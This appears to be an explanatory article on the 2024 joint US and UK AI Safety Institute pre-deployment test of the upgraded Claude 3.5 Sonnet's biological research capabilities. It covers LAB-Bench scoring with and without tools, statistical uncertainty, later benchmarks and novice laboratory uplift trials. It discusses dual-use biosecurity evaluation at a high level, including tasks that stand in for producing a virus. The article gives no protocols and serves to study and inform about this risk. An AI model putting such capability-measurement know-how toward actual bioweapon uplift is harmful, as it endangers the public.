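# The 2024 US-UK pre-deployment test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet: biological capabilities

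## The institutes, the model and the agreement to test it

In November 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI), both government bodies, published their first joint report on an AI model they had tested before its release. The model was an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large language model from the American company Anthropic. Large language models learn from vast amounts of text to answer questions, write, and carry out tasks on a computer. One part of the report covered how well the model handled practical tasks in biological research, and so how much it might help someone who wanted to use such research to cause harm.

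A pre-deployment test is an evaluation of a model that the public cannot yet use. A developer who learns of a problem at that stage can still change the model, strengthen its safeguards or hold it back. Until late 2023, the companies that built the most advanced models carried out most evaluations of them internally. The UK government pointed out in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that neither governments nor anyone else outside the companies could verify the results.

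### Two new institutes

Both governments announced their institutes in November 2023, around the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The British institute, UK AISI, was launched on 2 November, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had spent four months building the government's ability to evaluate advanced models. UK AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

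The UK government argued that it should do this work because developers' safety research followed no common standard of quality and outside evaluators should be free of commercial pressure. It also argued that testing a model for dangers to national security takes very sensitive knowledge that only governments have access to. In biology, for example, a company can check whether its model gets textbook material right, but it may not know which details would worry a state's weapons specialists.

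The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement science and standards. It followed from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and its task was to develop tests, evaluations and guidelines. UK AISI was explicitly not a regulator. By February 2024 it had about two dozen researchers and could not test every new model, so it chose which to test by estimated risk, using rough indicators such as how much computing power went into training.

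Both bodies have since changed their names. In February 2025 the British technology secretary announced that UK AISI would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better fit the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. The institute has been part of the Cabinet Office since July 2026, when the UK government broke up its old department (*Machinery of Government changes*).

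US AISI became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) criticized "censorship and regulations" but kept the center within NIST and biosecurity on its list of risks to evaluate. Biology therefore remained part of both the US and UK institutes' work after "safety" was dropped from their names. By October 2026, Reuters was using a newer name for the US center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

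### Why biology, and what "uplift" means

Much of the difficulty comes from dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tool can serve good and bad ends. A model that assists work with pathogens could speed up the development of a life-saving treatment or, as US AISI and UK AISI warned in their technical report, help harmful actors make and use dangerous biological agents. A high score on a biology test is therefore both good news and a possible warning, and readers cannot determine from the score alone which matters more.

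The second idea is uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it. Suppose two groups of novice bakers each try to rescue a failed sourdough. Both groups have a search engine, and the second also has an AI model. If four loaves in ten rise in the first group and seven in ten in the second, the difference is the model's uplift. The comparison matters because a model that repeats what anyone could find online adds little to the danger, even if it looks knowledgeable. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) also uses existing tools such as internet search as the baseline, but applies the comparison to bad actors attempting harmful tasks.

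That document also describes some of what officials had seen by early 2024. In many cases, language models gave users broadly the same information as web search, sometimes faster. In some specific uses, however, a model could coach a user and help with troubleshooting, which a search engine does not do. Models were also frequently wrong, and the institute thought they might even leave a novice worse off. On a set of 101 microbiology questions, the accuracy of the models that the institute examined rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Those figures do not by themselves show uplift, because answering questions is very different from doing laboratory work, but they explain why a government might want to build a test before the next model arrived.

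Measuring uplift properly takes human participants, time and a fair comparison group, and agreement on how to do it has been slow. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST was still asking the public to comment on a first draft of best practices as of 24 November 2026.

### From Bletchley to the August agreements

The political basis for testing before release was an understanding reached at Bletchley. In one progress report, the AI Safety Institute wrote that companies had "agreed that governments should test their models before they are released", and that it had begun doing so. In its February 2024 paper on evaluations, the institute wrote only that countries and leading companies had "recognised the importance of collaborating" on testing. On either account, the arrangement depended on the companies' goodwill.

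On 1 April 2024 Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding between their governments. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including the methods and infrastructure, and to collaborate on technical research. They would also explore staff exchanges and share information, within the limits of national law and their contracts. The most concrete plan was to carry out at least one joint testing exercise. Both that summary and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* specify that this exercise would use a publicly accessible model, a more modest aim than testing an unreleased one.

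The partnership had its first trial within three months. Before Anthropic released the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024, UK AISI tested a near-final version and shared its results with US AISI under the memorandum. MLex's *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* called the company's disclosure that it had shared the model "a rare move". Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, which describes the model and its safety testing, mentions the test but includes none of UK AISI's findings.

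US AISI did not have its own access to models until 29 August 2024, when it announced agreements with Anthropic and with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a memorandum with each company that would let the institute receive major new models before and after their public release. The parties would work together on research into evaluating capabilities and risks and reducing those risks. US AISI also planned to work closely with UK AISI to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The agreements were voluntary, and NIST's announcement mentions no power to delay or block a release.

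### The upgraded Sonnet and the joint test

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, less than eight weeks after that announcement. The company kept the old name, so the institutes called the two models "Sonnet 3.5 (new)" and "Sonnet 3.5 (old)". Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* reports that the score rose from 33.4% to 49.0% on a test of fixing real faults in open-source software, and from 59.4% to 65.0% on a set of graduate-level science questions. The new model could also operate a computer by reading screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes. Anthropic thought this skill was unlikely to add much to extreme biological or chemical risk unless a model also did well enough on tests of knowledge and skills.

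The word "joint" needs some care. The institutes did not sit down together and run one set of tests. In their summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, they describe "separate but complementary tests" in four domains. Each institute ran its own, and the two worked together on the methods and on how to interpret the findings. The division of labour looked like this:

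| Domain | US AISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Biological capabilities | Multiple-choice questions on research tasks, with a pilot in which the model could use software tools | Findings unpublished |
| Cyber capabilities | 40 public security challenges | 47 security challenges, 32 of them private |
| Software and AI development | Public tasks in which the model tries to improve another AI model | Private tasks in software engineering, general reasoning and work as an agent |
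| Safeguard efficacy | Public jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse) | Public and private jailbreaks |

The American tests drew on public material, while the British ones relied heavily on private test sets. An outside researcher can therefore look up the kind of question US AISI asked, but has to take much of the British work on trust. UK AISI had said in February 2024 that it kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the results. Readers can compare the two institutes' findings on cyber, software and safeguards, but the published biology results come only from US AISI.

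US AISI and UK AISI both had access to the model for what they called a limited period. They report that staff first ran trial versions of the evaluations on a separate set of practice tasks and checked the results by hand for anything in the set-up that had held the model back. Staff then adjusted the prompts and the computing environment before running the full evaluations. Afterwards, they reviewed the results and fixed a small number of bugs in the test tasks.

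People who use a model for months learn how to get the best out of it, so a test without a practice round will make the model look weaker than it is. A few rounds of adjustment cannot match months of public use, though, and the institutes expected users to find further ways to improve the model's performance. They had also tested a pre-release version, and noted that an updated version might give different results.

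### Anthropic's decision

The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release. Anthropic also had its own tests and its own rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASL). ASL-2 is for models that, in the company's assessment, do not pose a risk of catastrophic harm. ASL-3, the next level, is for models whose capabilities call for stricter safeguards and security.

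Anthropic had set numerical "thresholds of concern" for the June model in each area of risk, as cautious signs that a model was approaching ASL-3. If the model crossed one, the company planned to convene its Responsible Scaling Officer, its evaluation leaders and outside experts to decide whether the model needed more testing or more protection. The model stayed below the thresholds, and Anthropic classed it as ASL-2.

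In October Anthropic again assessed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. It ran automated tests of the model's knowledge, had people probe the model by hand, and measured uplift, meaning how much the model improved non-experts' performance on related tasks. Anthropic reported better results than before on evaluations of both knowledge and skills, but concluded that the upgraded Sonnet "does not require ASL-3 safeguards at this time", in CBRN or any other domain. The company published no scores for these evaluations, so readers cannot tell how close the model was to needing those safeguards.

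Anthropic alone made that judgement. The institutes did not approve the release, and they said nobody should take their results as an indication of whether a model "is safe or appropriate for release". UK AISI had said from the start that it would not designate any system as safe or accept responsibility for a developer's release decisions. In its addendum, Anthropic listed the joint test among its work with outside experts but reported none of the findings, so it is hard to know how much weight, if any, the company gave them.

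Anthropic received the results before the public did. The institutes published their summary and technical report on 19 November 2024, four weeks after the model's general release. They reported that in biology the model alone mostly scored well below human experts, and that software tools raised its performance, sometimes above the experts' level.

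## What was tested and how the model compared

US AISI took its biology questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) from the research organization FutureHouse. Most public biology benchmarks tested textbook knowledge, and by late 2024 models already scored at or near expert level on many of them. US AISI and UK AISI note in their technical report that small gains on such tests provide little information about a model's abilities or risks. LAB-Bench questions are closer to biologists' daily work, such as reading a chart in a paper or finding the mistake in a set of lab instructions. FutureHouse had also collected answers from PhD-level biologists, which gave US AISI a human baseline.

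### The questions

The public version of LAB-Bench has 1,967 questions in eight sets. US AISI used five of the sets, with 1,166 questions between them, for its main test:

- SeqQA (600 questions) covers reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences.
- CloningScenarios (33) covers multi-step plans for molecular cloning, in which biologists join pieces of DNA and copy the result.
- ProtocolQA (108) covers understanding and troubleshooting protocols, the written instructions for lab procedures.
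- FigQA (181) covers interpreting figures from biology papers.
- TableQA (244) covers interpreting tables from biology papers.

There are few cloning questions, but each should take a trained molecular biologist more than ten minutes, according to Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench*, a page in a public library of ready-to-run AI tests. The three sets that US AISI left out of the main test have 801 questions in total. Answering them depends on finding material in research papers, their supplementary files, or biological databases.

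The answers to a public test may be in a model's training data, because developers train models on text from the internet. FutureHouse kept a small part of LAB-Bench private for this reason, but US AISI used the public part. This problem is somewhat less likely here because FutureHouse published LAB-Bench in July 2024, after the April 2024 knowledge cutoff that Anthropic gives for the upgraded Sonnet.

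US AISI thought SeqQA, CloningScenarios and ProtocolQA might be particularly relevant to risk because they test core skills that people also need to work with dangerous organisms. But the link is loose. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, point out that FutureHouse did not design LAB-Bench to measure risky dual-use capabilities. For ProtocolQA, FutureHouse's researchers put artificial errors into public protocols and asked what had gone wrong. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble the ones people make in practice, and note that someone with bad intentions could look up the correct protocol.

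### How US AISI ran the test

US AISI put the same questions to three reference models: the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. The June Sonnet and GPT-4o had been publicly available for months, so their scores gave an idea of how much help anyone could already get. OpenAI had released o1-preview in September 2024.

The biologists who provided the human baseline had software and other outside tools for SeqQA and CloningScenarios, so US AISI gave the models a Python interpreter to run code for those two sets. It included packages for handling sequences, simulating cloning, designing primers (short pieces of DNA that mark where copying should start) and organizing data. US AISI did not expect these tools to help with questions about protocols, figures or tables, so the models answered those without them.

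A model with tools works in a loop. The testing software sends it the question, a description of the tools and a record of any earlier steps. The model writes out its reasoning, then proposes an action, such as running a few lines of code. The software runs the code in a sealed-off environment, adds the output to the record and sends everything back to the model. This continues until the model submits an answer or runs out of steps.

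A question might ask how many times a short pattern occurs in a sequence of 3,000 letters. Without tools, the model has to keep track of the whole sequence in text, and one mistake can make the answer wrong. With Python, it can count the occurrences with a line of code. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a harder successor to LAB-Bench, found that much newer models still made errors on conceptually simple tasks that required handling long sequences exactly.

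In trial runs before the full test, US AISI staff found some common errors that had little to do with biology. For example, a model sometimes failed to "escape" its inputs, which means marking special characters so that the interpreter treats them as ordinary text. Staff adjusted the tools to deal with such errors.

### Scoring people and models alike

Every LAB-Bench question has at least four possible answers. The test can also include the option "Insufficient information" for abstaining. In its main test, US AISI made the models answer every question and measured accuracy, the share of all questions they got right. The biologists had been free to abstain, so their raw scores were not comparable. US AISI corrected for this by giving them the average score of a random guess on each question they had skipped.

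Here is an example with invented numbers. A biologist answers 100 questions with four options each, gets 70 right and 10 wrong, and skips 20. Random guessing would get a quarter of the skipped questions right, which adds 5 points:

(70 + 20 × ¼) ÷ 100 = 75%

The correction treats a biologist who skips a question as having no idea of the answer, but experts can often rule out an option or two. If the biologist in the example could have narrowed each skipped question to two options, guessing would have added 10 points, for a score of 80%. The method may therefore set the human baseline slightly too low, which would make the models look better by comparison. US AISI's charts label the human figures as estimates. The cloning baseline needs particular care because Laurent and colleagues still attach caveats to the human results on that set.

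### Results with and without tools

US AISI published its biology scores as bar charts without printed values and described the main gaps in words. For the upgraded Sonnet, US AISI reported the following:

| Question set | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| SeqQA | Well below human experts | Slightly above human experts |
| CloningScenarios | Well below human experts | Well below human experts |
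| ProtocolQA | Well below human experts | No run with tools |
| FigQA | Well below human experts | No run with tools |
| TableQA | About level with human experts | No run with tools |

Tools made the biggest difference on SeqQA, where a Python interpreter raised the upgraded Sonnet's score from well below the human experts' to slightly above it. With tools, it also outscored all three reference models. The questions and the model were the same in both runs, so a test without tools would have badly underestimated what a user with ordinary software could get from the model. US AISI argued that where tools make a large difference, results with tools give a more accurate picture of both benefits and risks, because real users often have similar software. The biologists also had tools, so the run with tools is the fairer comparison.

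Tools also clearly improved o1-preview's score on sequences. US AISI did not report a clear gain for the June Sonnet or GPT-4o. But when US AISI and UK AISI repeated the test a month later with a new OpenAI model, tools helped every model on SeqQA.

Tools had no clear effect on CloningScenarios scores. The question set may be too small to reveal a modest improvement. The models may also have had trouble choosing the right plan, which a Python package for simulating cloning would not do for them. Or gains on some questions may have cancelled out losses on others, since a model can do worse with a tool if it makes mistakes in using it. The published results do not show which explanation is correct. Laurent and colleagues report that model scores on CloningScenarios have risen above the human level since the 2024 test.

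The model received both figures and tables as images. It matched the experts on tables but fell well short of them on figures. Answering a question about a figure may depend on judging the height of a bar or the path of a line, while a table prints its values. Laurent and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2026, when the leading models read figures well but tables even better.

Of the three sets that US AISI considered most relevant to risk, the upgraded Sonnet was slightly ahead of the experts on the one about sequences, where a computer could do the exact work. It was well behind trained biologists on the other two, protocols and cloning, where the questions were about planning experiments and working out what had gone wrong.

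### When the models could abstain

US AISI also ran all eight sets to replicate the evaluations in the original LAB-Bench paper. This time the models had no tools, but they could choose "Insufficient information". A low accuracy score could therefore come from wrong answers or from skipped questions, so US AISI also reported coverage, the share of questions that a model attempts, and precision, the share of those attempts that are correct.

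Suppose a model attempts 60 questions out of 100 and gets 36 right. Its coverage is 60%, its precision is 60% (36 out of 60), and its accuracy is 36%. The biologist in the earlier example attempted 80 and got 70 right, for a coverage of 80%, a precision of 87.5% and an accuracy of 70%. These numbers are invented, but they match the pattern US AISI generally found, in which the models attempted fewer questions than the human experts and were still less often correct when they answered.

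A model that skips the questions it is unsure of should do better on the rest, so the low precision suggests that the models were poor at recognizing which questions they could answer. The comparison with humans was uneven, though, because the humans had in many cases used tools that the models lacked. On SuppQA, which covers supplementary files, the models abstained from a very large number of questions because they did not have the material. They answered so few that US AISI warned of very large error bars on precision.

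### How certain the scores are

The error bars in US AISI's charts extend one standard error on either side of each score. The standard error estimates how much a score would typically vary if the test used a different sample of similar questions. To calculate it, US AISI took the standard deviation of the scores on individual questions, which measures how much they vary, and divided it by the square root of the number of questions. For questions that are simply right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a shorter formula:

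standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. If a model gets half the questions right, the standard error is about 9 percentage points for a set of 33 questions, like CloningScenarios, 5 for ProtocolQA, 4 for FigQA, 3 for TableQA, and 2 for a set of 600, like SeqQA. These figures illustrate the formula and are not US AISI's results. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many questions.

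Researchers often quote a 95% confidence interval instead, which is almost twice as wide. In the same illustration, it would extend about 17 points either way for CloningScenarios and 4 points for SeqQA. Each cloning question is worth 3 points, so a difference of three questions could make two models appear 9 points apart.

Even these ranges may be too narrow. The usual way to calculate them relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which works well for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions in which they knew the model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The method fails completely at scores of 0% or 100%. A model that answered all 33 cloning questions correctly would have a standard error of zero, which would wrongly imply that its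 true accuracy was certain to be 100%.

The SeqQA questions may not be independent of one another. They include several formulaic types of task, and a model that can do one example of a type will probably manage most of the others, so 600 such questions provide less information than 600 unrelated ones. When Miller adjusted for related questions on a reading test, the standard error more than tripled. Nobody has published that adjustment for the upgraded Sonnet's SeqQA score, but the possible dependence between questions is a reason not to make much of the model's slight lead over the human experts.

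NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, separates a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. US AISI's error bars suit the second, which is the relevant one here because the purpose of the test was to learn about biological capabilities beyond LAB-Bench. They are too wide for someone who only wants to know how well a model does on these 600 questions.

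### Comparing the four models

In their public summary, US AISI and UK AISI describe the upgraded Sonnet's performance on the biology questions as "comparable to reference models". This is best read as a description of the model without tools, because the summary has separate findings for the multiple-choice questions and for a pilot in which the model had tools. The model's lead on SeqQA comes from the pilot, so it doesn't contradict that description. The technical report's main chart combines results from both, with tool-assisted scores for SeqQA and CloningScenarios and unassisted scores for the other three sets. According to the summary, the model with tools "at times" exceeded the human baseline, which in practice means on SeqQA.

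The institutes warned that their comparison could not reliably rank the models, partly because staff had tuned the prompts and tools mainly for the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They accepted the risk of exaggerating the upgraded Sonnet's lead because they wanted to be sure of noticing if it was much better than existing models at something that could cause harm. The OpenAI models might have scored higher with prompts and tools designed for them. This is less of a concern for the lead over the June Sonnet on SeqQA, because the tuning favoured both Claude models.

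The institutes also gave each model the same number of attempts and the same message limit, without adjusting for the fact that some models use far more computing power per answer than others. Anthropic left OpenAI's o1 models out of its own comparison tables because they do a lot of computation before they respond, which makes direct comparison difficult. An equal number of attempts may therefore have favoured o1-preview, while the tuning favoured the Claude models. The published results do not show how far these effects offset each other, and the institutes cautioned that smaller differences might fall within the margin of error.

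Miller suggests comparing two models by the difference between their scores on each question. This is more precise because questions that are hard for one model are often hard for another, so some of the random variation cancels out. If two models each have a standard error of 9 points on the cloning set, the standard error of the difference between them is about 12 points when their results are unrelated. It falls to about 9 if their scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5. US AISI's biology charts show only a separate score for each model, so readers cannot do this calculation.

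Across the whole exercise, US AISI and UK AISI spent much less on running the models than paying people for the same work would have cost. They acknowledged that the results might therefore understate the models' abilities, since a determined user could pay for more attempts or build better tools.

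## What the report could not show, and what later tests added

In the disclaimer to their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI described their findings as preliminary and as a partial assessment of the upgraded Sonnet at one point in time. They did not intend the findings to settle whether the model was safe to release. Judging how likely a model is to contribute to harm, and how serious the harm might be, requires information that no set of questions provides, such as who might misuse the model and what skills and equipment they have.

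The institutes also named several weaknesses in the biology test itself. Over the next two years, they and other researchers found out how much some of those weaknesses mattered.

### Time and money

The tests may have missed some of the upgraded Sonnet's ability because access was short and spending was low. The institutes expected that longer access, larger budgets and more experiments with the software around the model would lead to firmer conclusions, and they planned more extensive tests after release.

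The next joint report by US AISI and UK AISI, published in December 2024, suggests how much limited testing can understate a model's abilities. It covered OpenAI's o1, with the upgraded Sonnet now among the reference models. US AISI again used LAB-Bench for biology. In the main test, o1 scored below the human experts on CloningScenarios, and tools helped only marginally. US AISI then had o1 answer every cloning question 20 times with tools and scored only its most frequent answer, which brought o1 to about the experts' level.

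If a model picks the right option half the time and spreads its other answers evenly over three wrong ones, then in 20 attempts it will choose the right option about 10 times and each wrong one about 3 times. Taking a vote across the attempts therefore raises its score on such questions from 50% to about 90%, without any change to the model. Voting does not help where the model's most common answer is wrong. A user can take the vote without knowing any of the answers, if they can pay for the extra attempts. US AISI did not try voting on SeqQA because of the cost. The 600 questions would have taken 12,000 attempts, compared with 660 for cloning.

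With only 33 questions, o1's match with the experts is approximate. Still, some of the upgraded Sonnet's shortfall on cloning might have disappeared if US AISI had scored it in October by the same method it used for o1.

Extra time can matter as much as extra attempts. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an overview of its first two years of testing, describes a cyber security case in which two weeks of focused work on the software around one model raised its score on a set of practice tasks by nearly 10 percentage points.

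One drawback of early access is that the model may not be finished. The version of o1 the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff adjusted the prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to tools might do better on many of the tests. With tools, o1 approached the performance of human experts on SeqQA, while the upgraded Sonnet had slightly exceeded it. Some of the difference between the two models may have come from the faults in the early version of o1.

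### Multiple-choice answers

A model can get a multiple-choice question right without working out the answer, by guessing or ruling out options that look wrong. In the Sonnet report, US AISI suggested open-ended questions as a clearer measure of what a model understands, and tried some in the o1 test.

Staff took five groups of 40 questions from SeqQA and removed the answer options. They chose groups in which every question has a single clear answer, such as the length of the DNA that a pair of primers would copy, so that software could still grade the answers. The models had Python tools in both formats. US AISI and UK AISI report that o1 and most of the reference models generally scored lower when they had to produce the answer themselves.

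The exception was a group of questions about how many pieces an enzyme would cut a sequence into, on which o1 and several other models did about as well in either format. After reading the logs, US AISI suggested that a list of options gives a model little help on these questions because it either finds the places where the enzyme cuts or does not.

Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one. For one question it gave a length of 380 when the answer key had 379. The grading software counted this as wrong, but a model choosing from a list would probably have picked 379 as the nearest option. Some of the drop in scores came from near misses rather than a lack of understanding. An error of one letter makes no practical difference to a rough estimate of a fragment's length, but one missing letter in a gene can garble everything after it.

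The human experts also answered multiple-choice questions, so the format alone does not explain the upgraded Sonnet's slight lead over them on SeqQA. But the model's score is probably higher than it would have been if the model had to produce answers without seeing the options.

### The unpublished British findings

US AISI tested the upgraded Sonnet on ordinary research tasks. It did not test the model's knowledge of biological weapons or its ability to help with plainly dangerous work, which it named as a gap for future evaluations to fill. UK AISI also tested the model's biological capabilities but withheld its findings, as it later did with o1. Neither report gives a reason. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that biology experts at the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped US AISI test o1, but the published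 biology results still came only from LAB-Bench.

UK AISI has since published some of its biology results in aggregate in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 systems and covers models released up to October 2025. The biology charts show the best score so far at each date without naming the models, so readers cannot look up the upgraded Sonnet's scores. UK AISI also keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse.

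One of its private tests has more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which experts with PhDs or similar experience averaged 38%. A model first beat the experts in early 2024. By 2025 the best models scored up to about 61%, which is 60% higher than the experts in relative terms. On questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment, the experts scored 44%. A model first beat them in mid-2024, and the best models later scored almost 90% higher than the experts, also in relative terms.

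These results are hard to reconcile with the American ones. UK AISI had seen a model beat experts at troubleshooting by mid-2024, yet a few months later the upgraded Sonnet scored well below experts on ProtocolQA, which also covers troubleshooting. The two institutes used different questions, formats and experts, any of which could explain the difference. But "below human experts" in the joint report describes performance on LAB-Bench, and the results of UK AISI's unpublished tests of the same model may have been more worrying.

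UK AISI also found that non-experts who used leading models to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9, presumably at the 95% level). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean 4.7 times as many successes. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the group with AI would have.

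Models did less well at designing plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. They could find the DNA sequences they needed but struggled to complete the design. For example, they joined sequences in the wrong order.

UK AISI still publishes selectively. In October 2026 it released *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, a test of whether coding agents can recreate specialized biological AI tools from limited public information. In it, the institute explains that it shares its chemical and biological findings directly with AI companies, British officials and allied governments.

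### What high scores can show

Ho and Berg, writing for the research organization Epoch AI in June 2025, argued that a low score on biology benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little to the risk, but that a high score is "highly ambiguous" because benchmarks leave out so much of what makes real work difficult. Their doubts about the planted errors in ProtocolQA are one example of this.

By that reasoning, most of the upgraded Sonnet's scores were low enough to be reassuring, but only if the testers got close to the best the model could do. The rise of o1 to expert level on cloning shows how much a score can depend on the testing method.

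Less than seven months after the joint report, Ho and Berg already considered LAB-Bench largely saturated, meaning that models scored too high for it to distinguish between them. They thought the Virology Capabilities Test was more informative because it covers practical know-how that is hard to find online. Models had outscored expert virologists on that test too. The virologists, who had internet access, averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

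Anthropic had by then applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a newer model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer clearly rule out the risks that ASL-3 covers. Ho and Berg found no strong evidence in the published tests that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic's precaution was largely justified, because the tests could not rule out that possibility.

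Laurent and colleagues published LABBench2 in May 2026 in response to the rising scores. It has more than 1,900 tasks, most of which are no longer multiple choice. A question about a figure may come with the whole paper, or with nothing, in which case the model has to find the paper first. Protocols are longer and more complex. The model also has to design an entire cloning procedure, which software checks by simulation, instead of answering multiple-choice questions about cloning.

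Laurent and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro on both LAB-Bench and LABBench2. Every model did worse on LABBench2 on every type of task the two benchmarks share, with differences in accuracy of 26% to 46%. Web search and running code helped a lot on some tasks, including finding papers and handling sequences. This supports US AISI's expectation in 2024 that search and access to the literature would raise scores. Even with tools, the models did poorly at retrieving exact records from biological databases.

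Newer models have come out since, so these results describe an earlier generation. The new benchmark also has the same weakness as the old one in that it includes few cloning tasks. There are only 14, so the score of a model that solved half of them would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

Developers have moved towards tests that look less like exams. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduced 100 tasks in which an agent interprets raw data from routine experiments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes another OpenAI test in which a model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 results that academics have not yet made public, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers.

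### Novices in the laboratory

None of these tests involved people doing practical lab work. US AISI wrote in both joint reports that studies of such work could better indicate a model's real-world effect. Without that evidence, it remained uncertain how o1's abilities might translate into risk.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two early laboratory pilots from 2025, with 8 and 10 participants. The 8-person pilot found no evidence of uplift. In the 10-person pilot, the group with AI did somewhat better, but it had too few participants to support a conclusion.

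In the summer of 2025, the research organization Active Site ran a much larger trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous exchanges.

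Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together stood in for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked alone, received no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff assessing samples did not know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, molecular cloning and producing a harmless virus. The results were well below what anyone had expected:

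| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people succeeded without AI and four with it. These numbers are too small to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

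Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, but this was not the estimate the researchers had committed to in advance.

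The researchers had selected the trial's models partly for their scores on LAB-Bench's ProtocolQA and cloning questions, but in the cloning task the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

The effect of AI is much easier to see in tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to several models outperformed a control group on seven of eight benchmarks. They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with an expert baseline. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, which suggests that people fail to use some of a model's ability even before lab work begins.

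Researchers disagree about why so little of this carried over to the laboratory. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. In the study by Hong and colleagues, participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos can show techniques that are hard to convey in text.

Another possible explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models were frequently wrong. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If errors held the novices back, a repeat of the trial with current models could find a larger effect. That remains a prediction, since more accurate advice does not guarantee that novices will do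 better in the lab.

UK AISI's own laboratory studies suggest a larger benefit. The institute reports that novices can succeed at difficult lab tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But it gives no success rates, and the heavier users may simply have been more motivated. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much participants used the models and whether they succeeded at growing cells.

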